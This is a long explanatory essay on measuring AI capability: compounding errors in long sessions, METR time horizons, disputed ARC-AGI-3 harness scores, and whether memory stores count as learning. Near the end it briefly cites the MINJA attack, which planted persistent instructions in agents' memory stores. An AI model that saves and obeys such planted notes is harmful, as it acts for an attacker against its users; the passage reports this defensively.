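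Even with no errors in the record, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This decline almost vanished in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and here larger models did no better. But with private reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. These results are reassuring for large reasoning models, although a hundred one-word turns is a very short text compared with a day of coding.

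Reasoning helped with planted errors but not with instructions given in pieces. In the addition task, each turn supplies everything needed for the next update, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. But the early turns in Laban and colleagues' conversations lack essential facts, so more reasoning probably gave the models more chances to guess.

*MIRAGE* (2026), a test of assistants that work with images and text, also found large differences between models. GPT-5 was correct on 76 of 100 items in all three conversation states tested. The reported degradation was 43% for the open model Qwen3-VL-30B and 98% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. The failures late in a conversation also differed from those after compaction, so they were not all part of one steady decline.

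### A hundred steps in a row

A long job gives a model more chances to go wrong, even if its context does no harm at all. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure is fatal, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

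H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance on a job of 693 steps, ten times as long. A test of single steps would barely detect this 0.9-point improvement.

In practice, a model may repair its mistakes, and its error rate may change during the session. Either could change the 37% figure substantially.

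| What happens to errors | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% of steps go wrong, and every error is fatal | 37% |
| The model catches and repairs half of its errors | 61% |
| The model catches and repairs nine in ten | 90% |
| It repairs none, and the error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% | 13% |

Self-conditioning matters only for jobs that can survive a mistake, because if the first mistake ruins the job, later ones make no difference. Suppose a job succeeds as long as no more than three of its 100 steps go wrong. With independent errors at 1% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. If the first mistake raises the error rate to 5% for the rest of the job, it succeeds only 67% of the time.

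Sinha and colleagues found that error rates can differ greatly between models. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first addition, but without reasoning its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. They also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would be making about one error in 10,000 additions.

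### What METR's time horizons measure

Longer and more realistic jobs are the subject of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements from an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it would complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has the form

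P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes on a new and larger set of tasks. In March it corrected an error in its curve fitting, and in May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gives no exact figure for that model because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

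If errors came at a constant rate over a task, this growth would mean that the rate had fallen by at least 78%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Assuming that errors are independent and fatal is therefore too pessimistic for current agents, which often recover.

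Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon doesn't show that it stays fully capable through a 16-hour session. The 16 hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR scores the finished task, so the horizon doesn't show whether the agent was as accurate near the end as at the beginning. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is low for most practical work. If the error rate were constant, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes.

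Actual failures are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended largely on the task, not just on how long it could avoid a mistake.

### When a session makes a model better

Some work requires a long context. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried.

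In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly coding, that ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. They copied a session's context at various points, asked a question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

The study mainly looked for changes in the models' manner. For example, a model that denies having preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favourite programming language after hours of debugging. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely their replies kept to an assistant's usual manner. The shift usually appeared early and did not build up, and compaction had little effect on it. Among models added in September 2026, Claude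 Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

A model's manner can change without any loss of ability, and even the size of the change is uncertain. The five judge models disagreed about whether the average shift across all 57 sessions was positive or negative. However, the session text also affected the models' work. When told to output a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models in that test broke the rule more often after real session text than after filler, and several models from other companies wrote much longer replies.

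Ding and colleagues found that text from a session made tool calls more accurate when a model was continuing the task the text described. They tested three models at 25 points, comparing this text with equally long text from an unrelated session. They attribute the gain to details such as file paths and error messages. The gain fell almost to zero when the next step belonged to a different task. The evidence is modest, because only one model's gain remained statistically significant when they counted missing or unreadable calls as failures.

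Learning something new during a session is harder to demonstrate. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a game about brewing potions. The player picked a potion, tried a sequence of ingredients and found out whether it worked. Each attempt stayed in the context, so the models could learn from it. Human players gradually explored and learned a variety of recipes, whereas most models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did badly throughout. Finding even one recipe this way is learning within a session. But the models chose which potions to brew, so the results are clearer evidence of what they tend to do than of what they could have learned.

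Length alone therefore seems to reduce performance somewhat, mainly in smaller models, though the controlled experiments used fairly short contexts and can't rule out a larger effect near the limit of the context window. The content of the context matters more, as does whether the facts arrive together or in pieces. "Late in a session" is too vague a condition for a claim about general intelligence, because the same model can do better after an hour of relevant work and worse after two turns of guessing. In S(q, c), the condition c must include the history's content as well as its length. Compaction and retained reasoning both change that history, and they can have a very large effect on the score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games.

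## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, the nonprofit's latest test of progress towards AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The weights and games were the same, but the harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier work Astra could see when it chose each move.

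### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games made by ARC Prize's own studio. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and any likeness to existing games, so that stored knowledge helps as little as possible.

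This design follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. A system that already knows a great deal may therefore fall short if it is slow to learn something new. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting moves in the game. It doesn't count reasoning between moves, though that reasoning still costs money to run.

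If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the AI takes a moves, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

A system that needs 100 moves where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the baseline is roughly the median number of moves among those who finished the level. Beating it earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level is worth 5/15 of the score and the first 1/15. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, when finishing would earn about 4%.

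An agent loses points both for getting stuck and for playing slowly. One that matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes 58% more moves than the baseline also scores 40%, though it has clearly understood more of the game.

A typical person would score below 100%. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

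### What each harness keeps

For each move, the harness sends the model a request containing the current grid, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out. The model can use only the information from earlier moves that the harness includes in the request.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The prompt in the launch paper tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. A model can therefore keep notes in its reply, but the harness discards its private reasoning, which isn't part of the reply, after every move.

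OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for at most 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 moves. A model could therefore lose what it had learned at the start of a level before it reached the end, unless it had written that down.

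The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing context. It retains the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long. For example, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the harness sends an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's service restores the reasoning behind it. This happens only within one playthrough, so contrary to some press reports, nothing carries over from earlier attempts at a game.

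Suppose a model rules out two explanations for how a block moves, then works out on its twelfth move that the block slides until it hits a wall. In the Standard harness, it has to write this down or work it out again from whatever grids are still in the record. It will probably note the rule but may leave out the rejected explanations, and could waste moves on one of them later. With the adapter, the model can still see its earlier reasoning until compaction, and a good summary would keep the important parts afterward.

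### Twelve results for one model

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
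| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The 62.7% is the best score with the Standard harness and the 99.9% is the best with the adapter, but they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to more than 80 at low effort.

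Effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again before every move, and more effort helps it do so. With the adapter, most of that interpretation is already in the context. The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that effort had little room to improve them, so it might matter more on harder games. The max run also cost about a quarter less than the run with no reasoning, because more effort per move meant fewer moves.

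With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, which is rather surprising. If that setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had none to retain, so much of the benefit may have come from better handling of the ordinary record, including compaction. ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results can't separate their effects. In the Standard harness, Astra also did twice as well with effort set to none as with low effort. Perhaps it wrote more of its working in the reply, where the harness would keep it, but this is a guess.

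ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so the differences within the adapter column may be chance, and quoting the best of six results is risky. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at max effort, while the live post gave 99.99%. The difference doesn't change any important conclusion about Astra, but quoting the best result could mislead badly on a test with noisier scores.

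ARC Prize's scoring formula also widens the gap between the harnesses. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level with the adapter. Halving the moves on a level quadruples its score, up to the cap. But the extra moves only partly explain the lower Standard score. TNW reports that Astra solved the game in both harnesses in 167 combinations of game and effort setting. If ARC Prize counted all 55 semi-private games at all six settings, that is 167 of 330 combinations, so Astra left about half of its Standard games unfinished.

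ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, since Astra would have scored far above 62.7% in the Standard harness if it had been that efficient there. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, drew on the same result when he wrote in OpenAI's launch post that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. His claim is fair for Astra with the adapter, but not in the Standard harness.

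### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of result after a disagreement over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official harness. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because the model had finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%. That analysis of 160 replays and reasoning traces prompted Bigio and Sanders to look at Sol's attempts.

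They noticed that Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress, and they blamed the discarded reasoning and deleted messages. They then ran Sol on the 25 public games, where it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. In the second setup, it produced about a sixth as much text. With its reasoning retained, Sol thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

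OpenAI argues that these settings are the normal ones because it trains its models to reason privately with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work the same way. A harness that removes the earlier reasoning tests the model under conditions unlike those it was trained for, so the score is weak evidence of how it will perform for users. Another argument comes from ARC Prize's own comparison with people. Human testers keep their train of thought from one move to the next, and nobody would expect them to reconstruct it from brief notes every time.

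ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. A bare harness also makes a model's shortcomings easier to see. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize reached Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the standard approach put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

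The comparison in The Decoder's headline doesn't hold up, though, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from the semi-private ones. Neither score can be safely converted into the other. The launch paper describes the public games as materially easier, and Sol's official scores of 13.3% and 7.8% are consistent with that. But according to ARC Prize's testing policy, as it stood in late November 2026, the public games are harder and scores on the semi-private set should be higher.

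### Did the score come from the harness?

According to TNW's headline, Astra's near-perfect score came from a harness, not the model. If the harness were mainly responsible, similar settings should have brought Sol close to 100% too. These are the results at max effort.

| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
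| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better context management raised Sol's score by 25 points but still left it far below Astra's. Sol might have done much better on the semi-private games, but its official scores suggest otherwise. Changing the model while keeping the harness roughly constant raised the score on the semi-private games by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the harness while keeping Astra added another 36 points. TNW's article calls the 55-point rise "an enormous jump", so it is more balanced than its headline.

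The 91 points can't be split into 55 from the model and 36 from the harness, because the split depends on which of them changes first. If Sol had scored 40% with the adapter on the semi-private games, the harness would have added 32 points to Sol's score, and the better model another 59. Neither order is the correct one, because the model and the harness work together. Retained reasoning is only as useful as the reasoning the model produced, and a model that understands a game quickly still loses moves if it keeps having to start again.

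ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This probably lets it fit more information about a game into a brief note, which would help explain why it did so much better than Sol in the Standard harness. Writing good notes is arguably a skill that a test of general intelligence should reward. But Astra's low scores at reduced effort suggest that its notes often left out something it needed.

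### General settings and help made for the test

Retained reasoning works for any long task, but a harness can also contain advice specific to ARC-AGI-3, and then the score partly reflects the work of the people who wrote it. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case by releasing a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100% on every public game. ARC Prize therefore refuses to put public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

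In another experiment in the launch paper, the help was less obvious. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

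Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the researchers worked from. Unless they had seen something close to the TR87 variant, their harness transferred to one new game, though it gained nothing on the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hand-made strategies are unreliable than that they never generalise. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead presents the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize draws much the same lesson. The experiment also shows that a score of 0% can be a poor measure of a model's abilities. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and use the controls well enough to play the TR87 variant almost perfectly once somebody had supplied the right strategy.

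The Decoder reports Chollet's rule for which kinds of help are acceptable. A harness is unacceptable if it was made to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. A general-purpose setting is acceptable if it wasn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every user of the company's interface can switch it on. Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test, while the replay harness and the Duke harness fail it. The rule depends only on where the help came from, so it doesn't determine whether a given harness extends a model's ability or replaces it.

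The launch paper also expects companies to build the best general ideas from harness research into the services they sell, as happened with step-by-step prompting. Compaction is already a setting in OpenAI's interface. ARC Prize can't see what happens behind a company's interface, and it acknowledges in its paper that a model may be using its own tools there. So what ARC Prize calls "the model" is whatever answers the request, and that may already be a small system.

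### NVIDIA's 100% with Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in the official harness, but NVIDIA reports a perfect score of 100 with the same model inside its own agent system, AVO. AVO solved all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 moves. NVIDIA didn't run AVO on the semi-private or fully private games.

AVO is harder to place under Chollet's rule than the Duke harness. NVIDIA first used it to speed up software for graphics chips, in one case running it for seven days without a break. It keeps a lasting memory of what it has tried, and a supervisor redirects the main agent when progress stalls. None of this is specific to games. But to play ARC-AGI-3, AVO needed a task interface, and NVIDIA based several elements of it on VISTA, an earlier system for playing the games. AVO received the grid as exact text and the available actions without descriptions, and had to discover the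 games' rules itself. Its core seems general, but its interface contains knowledge of the benchmark's format, which Chollet's rule forbids.

The 30% and 100% results also came from different games, effort settings and harnesses. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of what AVO contributed, although it wrote in a subheading that the project "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. VISTA had already completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5, in 7,542 moves, so finishing them didn't require AVO's particular design. The AVO and VISTA results show that Opus 5 can play all the public games very efficiently in a suitable harness, which no one would have expected from its official score. We can't tell from them how it would do on games that the harness designers couldn't have seen.

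### Preparation inside the weights

A rule about harnesses doesn't stop a company from training its model on similar games. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting too, and suspects that something similar happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the correct names for ARC puzzles, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

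Similar doubts apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed its lead on the test to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 results with those from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and statistically tied with Anthropic's Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

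Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't identify what training data Anthropic used. Astra came out even later, so such training may also have affected both of its scores. Specialised training would raise a model's scores in every harness, and might make it look stable when it is only well prepared. Keeping the test games private protects against memorised answers, but much less against practice on similar games.

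### Comparing one company's model with another's

Chollet accepts that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. An adapter score depends partly on how well the company manages context. If one company's model scores 97% and another's 99%, the second may score higher only because it writes better summaries when the context fills up. The Standard harness avoids that problem, but a common interface can still suit some models better than others, as OpenAI complained. The Standard harness comes closer to comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter compares the systems that customers would use.

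ARC Prize has changed its policy accordingly. In the spring, its launch paper said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, on the grounds that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with a new task. By late November, ARC Prize recognised both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter in its testing policy, and promised to report their results separately with clear labels. The policy still leaves extra tools, such as web search and code execution, off by default. It also set a limit of $10,000 per run, which all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded.

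Not every page has the labels. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, its score with the adapter, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its score without the adapter. TNW had criticised this comparison in September and admitted that its own launch coverage had made it.

The same list shows that high scores are no longer unusual. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Other recent models are far behind, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Without the harness labels, nobody can tell from the list how much of this spread is due to the models.

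ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a system matches human efficiency, on average, across private games it has not seen before. On the semi-private games, Astra essentially meets that standard with the adapter and falls far short without it. Buntz reports that ARC Prize does not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. But ARC Prize's definition of AGI refers to what a "system" can learn, and the same weights combined with two different harnesses make two systems with different results.

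As ARC Prize describes them, both harnesses preserve what a model works out during a game, but neither is meant to carry it into the next one. If Astra played the same game again the next day, it would have to relearn it, however efficiently it had learned it the first time.

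## Can a system that forgets between sessions be generally intelligent?

People disagree about whether a system can be generally intelligent if it has to relearn a game it learned yesterday, partly because they disagree about what counts as remembering.

### Text, stores and weights

Suppose a system playing a game works out on Monday that a block slides until it hits a wall. On Tuesday, its harness can put Monday's text, or a summary of it, back into the context. Or it can keep the text in an external store and retrieve it when a similar problem comes up. The store can be almost any size, but a rule is useless if the search misses it, and a note about blocks may not turn up when the next game has sliding penguins. *DYNA* (2026) describes a system of this kind that records new facts in a graph outside the model. New facts can't damage the model's existing knowledge, because the model never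 changes.

The remaining method is to train the model on Monday's experience, which changes the parameters θ so that the model can use the rule without any text about it in the context. But the same weights hold everything else the model has learned, so new training can erase old knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with the human brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in fairly separate groups of neurons while the neocortex changes gradually. Language models have no system like the hippocampus for storing new memories quickly and separately.

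Not every method fits neatly into this scheme. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged but trains small adjustments to the model's internal activity as it processes text. These adjustments persist and take up no room in the context, so they are more like a change to the weights than a note. The important difference is whether experience changes how the model processes text or only the text it is given.

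### A definition that tests memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to sort human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. Each of the ten domains is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

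| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The storage tests check whether a system retains what it has recently experienced. A tester might give the system a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher, then ask about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The question must come in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Both models scored zero in all three parts of this domain. The retrieval domain covers how fluently and accurately a model draws on knowledge it already has, and both models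 lost points there for making things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI, and they don't accept long contexts or searchable stores as solutions. They call these "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one domain to cover a weakness in another and so looks more general than it is. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't work for tasks that build up over weeks. They also argue that searching a database can't replace an integrated memory of experience.

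This criticism combines two claims. The first is that the workarounds perform badly over long periods, which may be true today but could change as harnesses improve. The second is that the workarounds wouldn't count even if they performed well. Better harnesses couldn't answer the second claim, because the test is run with external tools switched off.

It isn't entirely clear whether a memory store counts as an external tool, since the only example in the rules is internet search. If it doesn't, a store that held only text could earn up to six of the ten storage points, by a rough count of the published tests, with one each for preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short sequences and word lists. GPT-5's total could then rise to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to add-on memory as such, since they suggest that a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights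 might qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the underlying theory fixes the domains but lets the tester choose the conditions for testing memory and the rule for combining the scores.

The rule for combining scores matters because a plain average lets other strengths make up for a complete lack of memory. A system with full marks everywhere else would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would still have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its ten scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to the plain average, which lowers a system's score more when its abilities are uneven.

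Nobody seems to have published scores for later models. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) used figures from the original table. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to current models, especially their reasoning and vision. Storage has probably changed less than the other abilities, at least in models whose weights stay fixed after release.

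Forrester, a research and consulting firm, by contrast classed GPT-6 Astra as early-stage AGI despite the same weakness. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* acknowledges that with Astra "the learning dies with the run". But the early stage in Forrester's definition of AGI requires a system to refine its actions using contextual memory, and learning within one session was enough to meet that requirement.

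In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine domains can supply at most 90 points, so this is partly a forecast about memory. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but that ordinary research and engineering will probably be enough for everything else.

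### Are notes a kind of learning?

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) makes the most detailed case against counting notes as learning. It compares an AI memory store to a diary. A person who writes down a lesson has to consult the diary at the right moment to benefit from it, but can use a lesson they have absorbed anywhere. Xu and colleagues accept that a system may get better at its work as its store grows. But its weights in session t are the same as at the start (θ_t = θ_0), so without the notes it is no more competent than it was then.

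They also argue that notes can be a very inefficient way to learn, because of what they call the generalization gap. Imagine a firm with k standard contract clauses and a house rule for what happens when any two of them apply together. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs of clauses. A system with fixed weights stores n solved pairs and gets all of those right. For any other pair, the model has to work out the answer from the examples that the search returns, and it succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

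n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T that is higher than a, it needs

n ≥ N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 clauses, there are 4,950 pairs. If a is 60% and the target is 90%, the system has to store at least 3,713 solved pairs. With 200 clauses, it has to store at least 14,925, because the requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. If a system learns the rule in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, and for a simple rule this number may barely grow as clauses are added.

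This all assumes that a stays below the target, however well the search works. Xu and colleagues think this is realistic for specialised rules that were rare or absent in the model's training, such as a company's legal conventions. But if a rises to 80%, the system needs only 2,475 solved pairs, and if it reaches 90%, the gap disappears. A capable model might infer the house rule from a few cases, write it down in a sentence and apply it to every pair. ARC Prize observed something similar when Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do this, and say that their theorem does not cover that case.

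The comparison also favours learning in the weights over keeping notes, because the theorem assumes an idealised learner that is well suited to the rule. In practice, according to the paper, developers don't yet have a reliable way to keep updating a large model.

Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would fail in any field where a system with fixed weights consistently matched one that updates its weights, given the same experience and resources, on combinations of concepts that neither had seen. They propose testing this with agents that work for many sessions, meet concepts only separately, and then face problems that combine them. One agent would retrieve past cases, another would retrieve written rules, a third would update its weights, and a fourth would do both. No one has run a fair comparison of this kind on a leading model, and smaller studies have mixed results.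 Among those they cite, Yao and colleagues found that agents did better when their reflections were used to update their weights, particularly on new types of question, while Ovadia and colleagues found retrieval especially effective for supplying facts.

Their other claim, that a system with notes hasn't changed internally, is true and doesn't depend on any experiment, but it's less damaging than it sounds. Taking away a system's notes is comparable to undoing another system's weight update, and both systems would lose what they had learned. A more useful test is whether the system applies the lesson to a problem that doesn't resemble the original one and contains nothing that would lead a search to the right note.

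### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument for counting external records as memory. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

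If Clark and Chalmers are right, it seems unfair to dismiss an AI system's memory store as a contortion. But they don't count every notebook or reference book as part of its user's memory. They list four features of Otto's case, and AI memory stores match some of them better than others.

| Feature of Otto's case | An AI memory store |
|---|---|
| He relies on the notebook constantly | Matches if the harness searches the store for every request, but not if the user switches memory off or runs the model in another product |
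| He can get at the information easily | Partly matches, because a search is quick but may miss the right note |
| He trusts what he finds without checking | Largely matches, because notes reach the model as ordinary text in its context |
| He consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down | Doubtful |

Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the last feature was necessary. Nobody knows whether a language model consciously accepts anything, but we can ask whether the system checked a note before saving it, and often it didn't. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which succeeded 98.2% of the time in planting instructions that persisted into later sessions. Trusting stored notes automatically makes them more like memory but also easier to poison. Developers therefore have good reason to build systems that trust their notes less readily than Otto trusts his.

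Critics of the extended mind argument, including Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, replied that depending on an object doesn't make it part of anyone's mind. This objection is weaker for an AI system, which includes its memory store by definition. The more serious limitation of the comparison is that Otto's notebook supplies a fact. A written procedure can also help a model a great deal, but much of what people learn at work never gets written down and is hard to record in a notebook.

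### A man who couldn't form new memories

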